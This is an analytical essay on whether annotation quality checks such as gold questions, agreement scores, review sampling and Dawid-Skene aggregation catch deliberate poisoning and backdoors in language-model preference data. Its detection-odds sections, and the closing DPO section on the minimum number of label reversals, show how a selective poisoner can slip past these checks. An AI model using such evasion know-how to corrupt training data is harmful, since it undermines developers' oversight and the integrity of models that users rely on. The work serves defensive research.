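# Whether quality control against careless annotators also defends against deliberate data poisoning

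## Annotation quality checks and what a poisoner wants

Data annotation is the work of labelling, ranking or writing examples from which an AI model learns. Companies that train language models pay annotators to do this work in bulk. Annotators make mistakes, hurry and sometimes cheat, so the companies and their suppliers run quality control, which checks for error, low effort and spam. Data poisoning is a separate problem, in which a poisoner submits data to change what the trained model does. The change may appear on any input, or it may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Integrity controls are measures that aim to prevent, reveal or limit such tampering.

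Many annotation projects already pay for quality control. Whether it also protects against deliberate poisoning depends on what the checks measure and how much of the work a poisoner has to get wrong.

### One comparison, from the company to an annotator and back

A typical task is the preference comparison. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes each record as a prompt, two answers to it, and a binary label marking which answer a person judged better. A collection of these records is called preference data. The company usually draws both answers from the model it wants to improve. It can then use the labels to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and train the language model towards high-scoring ones. Or it can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

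Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption about preference labels, each answer has an underlying quality r, and a person prefers the first answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). People choose the first answer about 88% of the time if it is better by 2 units, and half the time if the two are equal. So honest annotators will sometimes disagree, and one odd label is very weak evidence of carelessness or poisoning.

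Large AI companies employ full-time annotation teams, but often through a vendor that recruits, pays and checks the annotators. There can also be more intermediaries. For *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2015), Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues posted a survey on the platform CrowdFlower, which forwarded it to third-party sites. Half of the workers came through one of these sites and almost a quarter through another. A company that gets its labels this way may know very little about the people who chose them.

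The vendor's first check is a screening test, which is either a short exam or a requirement for a good record on earlier tasks. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, describe one in unusual detail. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to sort Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. They admitted only people in English-speaking countries who had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of 98% or more. In trials, both restrictions raised agreement among workers. But agreement in the first two production batches was well below the trial level, because a few very productive workers were not reading the posts. Their approval rates were a poor guide to the quality of their work, since people who post tasks are often reluctant to reject work.

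During the work, the vendor can mix in gold questions, which are tasks that have known answers and look like the rest to the annotator. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that pays annotators a base wage, plus a bonus if their answers to the gold questions imply enough effort. It concludes that a good gold question needs a nearly certain answer and a format like that of the ordinary items. It also reports that current practice is often less rigorous, relying on an honour code or on laborious checking by experts.

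An agreement score measures how often annotators give the same label to the same item, so it needs no known answers. The simplest version is the share of labels that match the majority. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for agreement by chance. Labeling an item more than once is expensive, so teams typically send only 10–20% of items to more than one person, according to *The Eval-Set Poison Pill* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co. When an item has several labels, aggregation combines them into one. Rizoiu and colleagues, for example, collected eight votes on every post, kept the majority label, and threw out posts on which fewer than five workers agreed.

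Vendors can also monitor annotators' behaviour, such as seconds spent per item, long runs of the same answer, or a sudden change in accuracy. Cai and Li propose a subtler signal, based on choices between answers from two models of unequal strength. An attentive person should favour the stronger model more often than not, while someone clicking at random will split evenly. Cai and Li designed this check for ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts and so never see gold questions.

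The next check is second review, in which a more senior annotator or an expert judges a sample of the work again. Annotators who fail are removed, and others may redo their items. In the Brexit study, redoing the suspect workers' labels raised the agreement score from 0.746 to 0.87 in one bad batch and from 0.710 to 0.91 in the other. After that, the researchers used only workers on an approved list.

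Data that passes the vendor's checks goes back to the company, which mixes it with data from many other sources. Liu and colleagues point out that this mixing makes it infeasible to judge an annotator by how well the final model performs. The company may still run a dataset filter, a program or model that inspects finished training data and removes suspicious examples. The vendor's checks instead examine the people who made the examples.

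### Four people who hand in wrong labels

Wrong labels can come from people with quite different aims, and at least one contractor has admitted to sabotage.

| Contributor | Motive | Pattern of error | Knowledge of the checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless annotator | To get through the work; no aim for the model | Scattered, heavier on hard items | Little, and little interest in them |
| Cheat | Pay for the least effort | Random or fixed answers wherever nobody seems to be looking | Often good, since passing is how the cheat gets paid |
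| Crude saboteur | To damage the model or the employer | Wrong nearly everywhere | Little, or does not care |
| Adaptive poisoner | A particular change in what the trained model does | Right on almost everything, wrong on a chosen slice | Knows or guesses them, and behaves so as to pass |

Suppose four annotators each label 1,000 comparisons that have a clear right answer. A careless annotator who guesses on a fifth of them gets about 100 wrong. A cheat who guesses on all of them gets about 500 wrong, and a saboteur who reverses every label gets all 1,000 wrong. An adaptive poisoner who mislabels only the 20 items they care about gets 20 wrong, and so has the highest accuracy of the four.

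The security literature makes a similar distinction based on how the model behaves. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a non-profit software security foundation, separates sabotage, which worsens the model's responses to regular inputs, from targeted poisoning, which affects its responses only to specific inputs. OWASP considers sabotage relatively easy to detect, but targeted poisoning is hard to detect because testers mostly try regular inputs.

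Cheats deserve more attention than they usually get, because they may know the checks as well as an adaptive poisoner does. The two differ in what they gain. Liu and colleagues write the annotator's interest as U = G(w) − E(θ), where G(w) is the value of the pay w and E(θ) is the burden of the effort θ. A bonus for passing gold questions makes diligence worth the effort, so it should motivate careless annotators and cheats alike. A poisoner also gains whatever the changed model is worth to them. The bonus doesn't affect that gain, and the poisoner works carefully on ordinary items only to stay on the project.

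The same formalism also leaves out the poisoner in another way. In their models of preference labels, θ runs from 0, where the annotator labels at random, to 1, where the annotator is fully committed, and it stays the same from item to item. Describing someone who reverses labels would require a negative θ, and describing an adaptive poisoner would require one value on most items and another on the chosen slice. Cai and Li's measure of attentiveness also runs from 0 to 1. Both papers set out to study effort, and these are reasonable models of it, but a method's success at estimating effort is not evidence that it would detect someone who works hard and occasionally lies.

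### The trouble with "malicious"

Much of the published work on annotators does not distinguish between these four people, and the word "malicious" causes most of the confusion. Gadiraju and colleagues call workers malicious if they have ulterior motives that depart from the instructions, which includes both people who sabotage a task and people who rush through it for money. They use "untrustworthy" more narrowly, for workers who wrongly answer one or more simple gold or attention-check questions, and add that these workers need not be malicious.

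In their survey, 432 of 1,000 workers failed at least one of two such questions. The job paid 20 cents, and the researchers had deliberately left off some of the platform's usual controls. The result is reasonably consistent with their earlier finding that workers on these platforms mainly want to maximise pay and minimise effort, and it shouldn't be read as evidence that all 432 were saboteurs.

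Rizoiu and colleagues flag as "malicious" any worker who agrees with the majority of the other annotators on under 25% of items. But the workers they describe were cheating to save effort, by labelling at random or by some fixed rule, not to poison the data.

The 25% rule would catch someone who always answers "for Brexit", because only 4.5% of the texts in the finished dataset carry that label, which puts their score far below the cut-off. Someone who picks at random among the three labels would match the majority about a third of the time, so on average they would pass. A worker who chose "neither" every time without reading the texts would agree with the majority on roughly three items in four, because 77.9% of the texts carry that label. That is well above the 50% that the researchers required for their approved list. A worker who got every pro-Brexit text wrong and everything else right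 would score around 95%.

The rule is still reasonable for its purpose, since agreement rose sharply after others redid the flagged work. The paper tested agreement scores on workers who didn't bother to read, but it lists "malicious worker detection" among its contributions. A reader who takes that phrase literally will think the scores have been tested on poisoners.

An annotator who means no harm can also look like a poisoner. A tianpan.co post describes an annotator with strong opinions about politeness or tone who innocently tilts thousands of labels the same way. A poisoner could leave the same pattern. Annotation logs record answers and times but not motives, so a study's claim to have found malicious workers is only as good as its description of what they did.

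### Two claims about what the checks are worth

The case for relying on quality control is that its checks do not depend on the annotator's motive. A wrong answer to a gold question fails the check whether the annotator was tired or hostile. On this view, a poisoner who wants to teach a model something false has to submit labels that a careful person would not give, and a check could catch any of them. If five people judge each item, the other four outvote a single hostile annotator. A record of who labelled what also lets the company withdraw everything a suspect labelled, and screening makes it harder for the suspect to return under another name. The company already keeps these records and collects repeated judgments for quality control, so using them for security adds no expense.

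AATMF's *Annotation Quality Attacks*, an entry in a practitioners' catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states this position most plainly. It lists hidden gold questions first among ways to detect hostile annotators, and rates redundant labelling with robust aggregation as a high-value mitigation. A companion entry, *Annotation Manipulation*, recommends computing statistics on each annotator's labels. SecPod, a security vendor, recommends using several labellers to validate the labels, advice it takes from an OWASP list of machine-learning risks.

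Government guidance offers limited support for using annotator checks against poisoning. *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, includes "data quality control" among its mitigations for poisoning. It describes this as detecting poisoned samples through integrity checks, statistical deviation or pattern recognition, which differs from testing annotators with gold questions. The agencies also apply the logic of redundancy to web pages, suggesting that an image's caption be trusted only when it appears on many different sites.

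Their sentence on quality control also matches one in OWASP's guide almost word for word, so the two hardly count as independent endorsements. OWASP then qualifies the point, saying that standard data quality checks are "not sufficient", because someone may have altered the data on purpose, and that they help only "somewhat" against malicious changes.

The opposing claim is that a poisoner can pass these checks and still do harm. Gold-question scores, agreement scores and approval rates are all averages, so a poisoner can keep them high while corrupting part of the data. Good work on the rest earns the trust that gets the corrupted part accepted. On this view, a better score may only mean that the attacker is more patient.

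The tianpan.co post argues that agreement scores are poor at finding an annotator who follows the consensus on easy items but diverges on a small slice. It describes an unnamed team whose evaluation data, the examples used to test a model, included 11% graded by one person who was too lenient on a single kind of failure. Because this is an anecdote about judgement that drifted without malice, it illustrates the mechanism but proves little about attackers. The post also calls hidden control items the "single highest-leverage intervention" for labelling quality, and the two claims are largely compatible.

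The remedies recommended by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support the same conclusion. Its *Machine learning principles* distinguishes data that is "benignly but badly labelled" from data that an adversary has mislabelled on purpose. Against deliberate mislabelling by insiders, it advises vetting labellers to a level that fits the possible harm or, where vetting is not feasible, limiting any one labeller's influence, for example by never giving one person access to the whole dataset. Neither step involves measuring anyone's accuracy. Gadiraju and colleagues expected in 2015 that adversarial workers would learn to get past common gold questions.

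Both sides can agree that quality checks catch crude saboteurs. They disagree about how often the checks cover the items a poisoner cares about, and about how many bad labels it takes to change a model. Researchers express the number of bad labels either as a poison count, the number of training examples the poisoner controls, or as a poison fraction, the poisoner's share of all training examples.

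Liu and colleagues want gold questions with nearly certain answers. For preference data, under the Bradley-Terry model, that means pairs in which one response is much better than the other. When the two responses are close in quality, honest annotators disagree, so a gold question can't mark either choice wrong. A consistent bias across many close pairs could still show up in an annotator's overall statistics, but it would look much like that of a sincere annotator with strong opinions about tone.

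## The odds that a gold question or agreement score exposes a poisoner

Suppose a vendor hides 20 gold questions in an annotator's work, each with two possible answers, and keeps anyone who gets at least 16 right. If the annotator has the same chance p of getting each one right, and one answer doesn't affect another, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed from k = 16 to k = 20

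C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which k questions the annotator gets right. The formula also assumes that annotators can't tell gold questions from ordinary ones, but some can.

| Annotator | Chance of getting each gold question right | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0.6% |
| Is 60% accurate | 60% | 5% |
| Is honest and 95% accurate | 95% | 99.7% |
| Is 95% accurate but reverses 10% of answers at random | 86% | 86% |
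| Is 95% accurate but reverses 2% of answers at random | 93.2% | 99% |
| Is 95% accurate but reverses only a subject absent from the gold set | 95% | 99.7% |

The test works very well against random clicking and would stop a saboteur who reverses every answer. But it has almost no effect on someone who reverses 2% of their answers, and none on a poisoner who targets a subject missing from the gold set.

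A stricter pass mark doesn't help much. At 19 out of 20, the annotator who reverses 2% at random would fail 40% of the time, but an honest one would fail 26%.

One or two gold questions on the poisoner's subject rarely expose the poisoner. A poisoner who reverses the answer to one such question still passes 98.7% of the time, and one who reverses two passes about 95% of the time. The vendor set the pass mark to allow a few mistakes, and the poisoner can use that allowance on the chosen subject. With five such questions, a quarter of the set, the chance of passing falls to 11%.

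### How vendors size and choose gold sets

Twenty control questions per person is a realistic number. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out how many to use when each person answers a fixed number of items, ℓ. Control questions show whether someone's estimates run high or low, but each one uses up an answer that could have gone to an ordinary item. If each person answers k control questions and each ordinary item gets r answers, the average squared error of the combined estimates is (σ²/r)(1 + 1/k), where σ² is the random variation in a single answer. Raising k lowers r, and the error is lowest when k is roughly √ℓ, or about 20 control questions for someone who answers 400 items. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) repeat this as a rule of thumb in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*.

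The rule is meant for collecting accurate numerical estimates, such as prices, from honest people. It assumes that each person's bias is the same on every item, which isn't true of an adaptive poisoner. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also analyse a method that scores people partly on their agreement with one another. This method needs fewer control questions, and just one in the limit of very many items. They warn that it may do badly if its model of the workers is wrong. So a company that followed this advice to save money could end up with very few gold questions and a model of its annotators that leaves out poisoners.

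For preference data, Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred. They select the pairs on which an existing reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50/50, and experts can then remove doubtful pairs. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these questions separated careful from careless work better than questions that told people which answer to select.

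Earlier projects also favoured easy gold questions. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) used tasks of 50 comparisons, a fifth of which were gold items on which people agreed overwhelmingly. The gold items greatly reduced cheating. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of image captions, started with clear examples and required 70% accuracy on them. The researchers revised or dropped any that workers consistently got wrong, and added items on which all three annotators had agreed.

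Choosing gold questions with clear answers makes sense because uncertain ones mostly exclude honest annotators. If honest annotators had only a 75% chance of matching each gold answer, 59% of them would fail the 20-question test, while a random clicker's odds would stay the same.

But the same selection removes the close pairs that a poisoner would use to tilt a model's tone or recommendations. Someone who wants a backdoor needs examples that contain the trigger, and the company won't write gold questions about a trigger it doesn't know exists. Gold questions are most useful against a poisoner who wants to teach the model a plain falsehood on a subject the questions cover.

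Drawing gold questions at random from the work would avoid some of this bias but would often miss small subjects. A subject that makes up 2% of the work has a 67% chance of being absent from a random set of 20 questions, and a 13% chance with a set of 100. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi et al., 2021) advises that an entrance test of gold questions should cover the different questions in the task. This is sensible, but it gets expensive if the task is to judge answers on any subject. The survey also notes that people usually turn to crowdsourcing when the right answers are hard to get.

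The mix of correct answers among the gold questions matters too. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, had workers sort search results into four categories, and almost 83% of the results belonged in one of them. If 20 gold questions had the same mix, someone who always chose the most common label would get at least 16 right about 74% of the time without reading anything. Le and colleagues gave five groups of workers gold sets with different mixes, and majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group whose gold set had nearly equal numbers of the two main answers.

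Slides by Ipeirotis (2011) describe a real worker who rated almost every website G. The worker was right on an estimated 99.9% of G sites and wrong on an estimated 99.2% of X sites. If X sites were 2% of the work, the worker's overall accuracy would be about 98%. Calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer (G or X) exposes this worker. It wouldn't expose someone who poisons preference data on one subject, because the correct answers in that data are "first" and "second", and the poisoner's errors fall on both.

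All these odds assume fixed accuracy, but annotators choose how hard to work. Liu and colleagues prove that if the pass mark stays fixed as the number of gold questions grows, an annotator who weighs pay against effort will move towards the lowest effort that still passes. A poisoner has a reason to stay well above that minimum.

### Agreement scores and background noise

Agreement scores can cover items that gold questions miss. Suppose the vendor knows how often an honest annotator's label matches a reference, such as the majority of the other annotators. Call this rate a. The vendor wants to notice if one person's rate falls by δ, using a test that wrongly flags an honest annotator 5% of the time and catches a real fall 80% of the time. The US standards agency's statistics handbook, in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, derives the number of labels for this kind of test from the normal approximation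 to the binomial. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² · a(1 − a) / δ²

To detect a fall of 2 percentage points in agreement, the vendor needs about 2,900 labels if normal agreement is 75%, but only about 730 if it is 95%. (Allowing for the slightly larger variation after the fall gives about 2,950 and 820.) This is the best argument for quality control as a security measure, because clearer instructions and better annotators reduce ordinary disagreement, which makes small deviations easier to see.

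The benefit is larger than these figures indicate. Someone who reverses 2% of their labels at random lowers their agreement by less than 2 points, because some of those labels would otherwise have disagreed with the reference. The fall is 2% × (2a − 1), where a is their agreement rate without the reversals. That is 1 point in the noisy data (75% agreement) and 1.8 points in the clean data (95%). Detecting this person takes about 11,600 labels in the noisy data and about 900 in the clean data.

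Only labels on items that someone else has also judged count towards these totals. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week and a second person judges 10–20% of them, the annotator would take between one and just over two years to reach 11,600. Reaching the total of 900 for the clean data would take five to nine weeks.

Preference data is usually closer to the noisy case. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among people who judged 300 pairs, and considers that high because the usual range is 60–75%. People also don't reliably agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When the original preference had been slight, they preferred the same answer in 17 of 29 cases. These samples are small, but they suggest that much of the disagreement on close pairs isn't caused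 by carelessness.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how this noise affects an expert's check of an annotator. In their model, the chance that the two agree is (1 + cη)/2, where η is the share of items on which the annotator pays attention and c measures how clear-cut the comparisons are. If 95% of people prefer the same answer to each item, c is 0.81, so an attentive annotator agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a random clicker 50%. If the split is 75/25, c is 0.25 and the attentive annotator agrees only 62.5% of the time. On three of the four real datasets they examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to judge one annotator with reasonable confidence. On the fourth, where most preferences were clear, the expert would need far fewer.

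Those figures are for detecting people who guess, and even for that purpose Liu, Wang and colleagues consider the expert check infeasible at that scale. They instead propose showing the annotator some items twice and counting how often the two labels match. This avoids the problem of differences in taste between people, and it should work against guessing. But a poisoner who reverses the label on the same item both times is consistent, so this check can't distinguish them from an honest annotator.

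When one answer dominates, annotators can also have high agreement without agreeing on the exceptions. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time on one of the checks. But both chose the same answer for nearly every item, so they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa was slightly below zero.

So far the vendor has averaged over all of an annotator's work, but it would need very little data if it knew which subject to check. Suppose three of a poisoner's reversed items also go to other annotators, in data where normal agreement is 95%. The poisoner would disagree with the reference on all three 86% of the time, while an honest annotator would do so about one time in 8,000.

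But the vendor doesn't know which subject the poisoner is targeting. With 500 annotators and 50 subjects, there are 25,000 combinations, and checking three items in each would produce about three false alarms, which is manageable. At 75% agreement, the same search would produce about 390 false alarms and catch the poisoner only 42% of the time.

This calculation favors the vendor by assuming that honest disagreements are independent. Real annotators have opinions, so their disagreements cluster by subject, and there would be more false alarms than calculated. Even the simpler test of overall agreement would flag about 25 honest people out of 500. If one of the 500 were a poisoner, poisoners would make up roughly 3% of those flagged, on average.

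### Finding a bad label and recognising it

Suppose 250 of 100,000 finished items are poisoned, which is plausible because a few hundred examples can be enough to change a model in some training experiments. In a second review, reviewers re-check a random 2% of the items, or 2,000. Their sample will include five poisoned items on average, and the chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.98^250, or 99.4%.

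That near-certain detection depends on reviewers recognising every poisoned item they check. If they recognise only one in twenty, each poisoned item has a 0.1% chance of being both sampled and recognised, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.999^250, or 22%. If they recognise half, the chance is 92%. With reviewers who recognise one in twenty, the company would have to re-check about 24,000 items to raise the chance to 95%.

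The US standard on sampling in financial audits, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, distinguishes the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from the risk that an auditor examines a misstatement and fails to recognise it. A bigger sample reduces only the first risk. Annotation reviewers may likewise examine a poisoned label and fail to recognise it, because they don't know the subject or because the two options being compared are so close that either choice looks reasonable.

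Reviewers may also notice that a label is wrong without suspecting that it was deliberate. If honest work is 95% accurate, the 2,000 re-checked items will contain about 100 ordinary mistakes as well as the five poisoned labels. Sorting the mistakes by annotator can help. If one person supplied 1,000 labels, including all 250 poisoned ones, a 2% re-check of their work would find about six errors in 20 items, while an honest annotator would average one. If that person supplied 10,000 labels instead, the re-check would find about 15 errors in 200 items, while an honest annotator would average 10, and roughly one honest annotator in 13 would do at least that badly. Both examples assume that reviewers spot every error.

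The overall accuracy figure is even less helpful, because 250 wrong labels in 100,000 can lower it by at most 0.25 percentage points, and an estimate from 2,000 re-checked items has a margin of error of about one point either way.

Even if the reviewers recognised all five poisoned items in an average sample, about 245 others would remain unless the company traced the five to a person and withdrew that person's other work.

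The recognition rate is the most important number here, and it can't be derived from probability theory. The one-in-twenty figure is only an assumption, and the real rate will vary with the subject, the reviewers and the poisoner's skill. A company could measure it by planting poisoned labels in its own review queue and counting how many the reviewers report.

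## What has been proved about workers who lie on purpose

A second review works only if someone can recognise a bad label. Statisticians have tried to avoid this requirement by estimating each worker's reliability from the labels alone, and computer scientists have proved limits on how much deliberate false labelling any method can tolerate. The proofs rest on assumptions about how workers mislabel data, which a poisoner can choose to violate.

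### Reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) addresses patient records, where several observers may report the same fact and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates, listing the chance of each possible report for each true answer. It assumes these rates are the same for every item and that one observer's mistakes are independent of another's. The simplest version, the one-coin model, gives each observer a single error rate.

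The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", alternates between estimating workers' error rates and estimating the correct answers. It can start from the majority answers and measure how often each worker departs from them. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to workers with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

A case with three workers and two possible answers shows why it needs no gold questions. Let pᵢ be the chance that worker i is right, and let sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, so that s is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two workers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of (1 + sᵢsⱼ)/2. If cᵢⱼ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, then cᵢⱼ = sᵢsⱼ, and

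s₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose workers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so s₁ = 0.8 and worker 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for worker 2 and 70% for worker 3.

But s₁ = −0.8 fits the data just as well. If the three workers were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they would agree with one another exactly as often. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) extends the model to adversaries and faces the same ambiguity. Its method can separate the two groups, but it needs either a trusted annotator or an honest majority to tell which group is honest.

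If most workers are honest, the model handles crude sabotage very well. A worker who reverses nearly every label gets a strongly negative s, so aggregation can flip their labels back.

A selective poisoner violates the assumption that a worker's error rate is the same for every item. Suppose a poisoner mislabels 2% of items, all on one subject, and labels the rest correctly. The model estimates their accuracy at 98%. On an item about the chosen subject, two honest workers who are each 80% accurate give the right answer and the poisoner gives the wrong one. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds favour the poisoner's answer by 49 to 16, so the model assigns a 75% probability to the wrong answer. The next round of estimation counts the poisoner's label as probably correct, which raises their estimated accuracy further. If a third honest worker with the same accuracy also gave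 the right answer, the odds would be 64 to 49 against the poisoner's answer.

Colluders break the assumption of independence, and the damage can be worse. Suppose two workers always copy each other and are right 60% of the time, while an honest worker is right 80% of the time. Each colluder agrees with the honest worker on 56% of items. The formula above then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for both colluders and 56% for the honest worker.

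In the experiments in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020), adversaries did more damage when they coordinated more closely. Adversaries who act independently still satisfy the one-coin model and look like ordinary workers with little skill.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) drops both assumptions for almost half of the workers, who may collude perfectly and vary their error rates from task to task. It still gives an efficient algorithm that consistently estimates workers' error rates. This is a strong result against colluders who are often wrong, but it helps much less against a selective poisoner, whose true error rate is low.

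### Random noise and malicious noise

Learning theory studies how many wrong labels a learning method can tolerate, regardless of who supplied them. In the Angluin–Laird model of random noise, each label has the same probability η of being reversed, independently of the others. Learning is possible in principle at any noise rate below one half, given enough data. *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains that at exactly one half, the labels carry no information. Below that rate, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 6 at a noise rate of 30% and 100 at 45%.

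In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li replace random errors with an adversary who, with probability η, supplies the next example and chooses both its input and its label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and can see everything the learning algorithm has done so far. To guarantee an error rate of at most ε, the learner now needs η to be below ε/(1 + ε). For a 1% error rate, malicious examples must make up less than 0.99% of the data. As *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* points out, this limit holds no matter how many examples the learner collects.

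The formula can be derived by considering two plausible rules that differ only on one subject, which makes up a share ε of all inputs. If the adversary controls a share η of the training data, honest examples on that subject make up (1 − η)ε of the data. If all the adversary's examples are on the same subject, with the opposite label, the two labels are equally common when η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). The learner can then only guess between the rules, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of ε. For a subject that makes up 2% of the inputs, the adversary needs just under 2% of the data.

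How well this describes an annotator depends on the job. Someone who writes examples can choose both the input and the answer, much like Kearns and Li's adversary. Someone who labels items that the company assigns at random has far less control. If they label 2% of all items, they will see about 2% of the items on any subject, and reversing every one of them leaves the other 98% intact. Random assignment therefore limits the damage a lone labeller can do, but this protection is lost if labellers can pick their own tasks from a queue.

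In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of examples with one who chooses the subset. They prove a strong equivalence between the two for efficient methods that must work on any distribution of inputs, but show that the two can differ greatly when the distribution is fixed in advance.

These results cover the worst case for learning a yes-or-no rule. A real poisoner knows less than these adversaries, and a language model has information besides the labels. Still, the theory explains why a dataset with 20% careless errors can be usable while one with 2% deliberate errors is not.

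### A guarantee that survives collusion

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that an organiser can get good data even if most workers are hostile. In its setting, n workers rate n items, such as examples that other workers wrote. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and the organiser wants to keep the best fraction β of them. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, meaning their ratings match the organiser's on average and their errors are independent. The rest can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave.

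Each worker rates up to k items, assigned at random, and the organiser personally rates k₀ items. The theorem requires

k ≥ Ω(1 / (βα³ε⁴)) and k₀ ≥ Ω(log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²))

where Ω hides a constant factor. With a probability of at least 99%, the organiser can then select βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best. Neither requirement grows with n, so a much larger project needs no more ratings from the organiser.

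The proof depends on reliable workers roughly agreeing about which items are better, which puts them in one large cluster. If a fraction α of the workers are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. If a quarter are reliable, for example, there are at most four candidate groups, and the organiser can test each against their own ratings. Any two workers will rarely have rated the same item, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it looks for a simple overall pattern, a low-rank matrix, that fits all the ratings at once.

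If reliable workers are in the minority, the organiser has to rate some items too. A group of colluders could imitate the reliable group's ratings exactly, but with the items shuffled, and the workers' ratings alone wouldn't show which group was reliable. The organiser rates items after everyone else has finished, so the colluders can't adapt to which items the organiser picks. This is an advantage over gold questions, which annotators see during the work and might recognise.

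The organiser has to do only a modest amount of rating. If half the workers are reliable, the organiser wants to select half the items and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 740 ratings by the organiser, before multiplying by the hidden constant, but 160,000 by each worker. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the organiser's number is close to the lowest possible, but that the workers' number could probably be reduced. The theorem is therefore better read as a proof that the problem can be solved than as a plan for a project.

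The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the selected items. If the organiser keeps 50,000 out of 100,000 items with ε at 0.01, the theorem allows a loss of quality equal to 500 worthless items. Those could all be on the subject the poisoner cares about, which may be enough to change a model. Reducing the allowance to 50 items means dividing ε by ten, which multiplies the work required of the workers by 10,000.

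It also does not help with items that look good to everyone. Reliable workers and the organiser may both rate a well-written example with a hidden trigger highly.

### What one reversed preference does

A preference comparison may have no true label to recover, so the proofs here ask how far reversed labels can move the trained model.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, answer this for DPO with log-linear models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training on people's preferences. A log-linear model represents each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features ψ, which form a vector of length at most 1. It picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(ψ · θ), and training adjusts only the parameters θ. This is a considerable simplification, because a language model also learns its features.

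Training repeatedly adjusts θ against the gradient, a vector that adds up the contributions of all the comparisons. For one comparison, let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. Let z measure how strongly the model currently favours the preferred answer, relative to its starting point, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The honest label contributes −β(1 − σ(z))v to the gradient, where β is a DPO setting. The reversed label contributes βσ(z)v. The difference is

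βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv

The terms in z cancel, so one reversal shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. A poisoner who knows the features can calculate that shift in advance, and the total shift from several reversals is the sum of their individual shifts.

Random and deliberate label reversals differ so much because of how the shifts they cause in the model add up. The sum of 10,000 equally long shifts is only about 100 times as long as one shift if their directions are unrelated, but 10,000 times as long if they all point the same way. Random reversals in real data don't cancel completely, because each one works against what the model learned from honest labels. They mostly weaken that learning, whereas a poisoner can choose reversals that together train the model to learn something different.

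The same reasoning gives a minimum number of reversals. Let g be the gradient of the honest data at the model the poisoner wants, which measures how strongly the honest labels pull away from that model. The reversals must cancel g. Features have length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and each reversal contributes at most 2β. The poisoner therefore needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) reversals, or (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β) if they can accept a remaining gradient of length ε.

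The minimum number of comparisons a poisoner must reverse depends on the target. If the poisoner wants to change the model's behaviour everywhere, every honest comparison may pull against the change. With an average net pull of 0.1β per comparison, the poisoner must reverse at least 5% of the dataset, however large it is. But if only 100 of 100,000 comparisons bear on the poisoner's subject, and each pulls in the same direction with strength β, the minimum is 50 reversals. Adding a million comparisons on other subjects wouldn't raise it.

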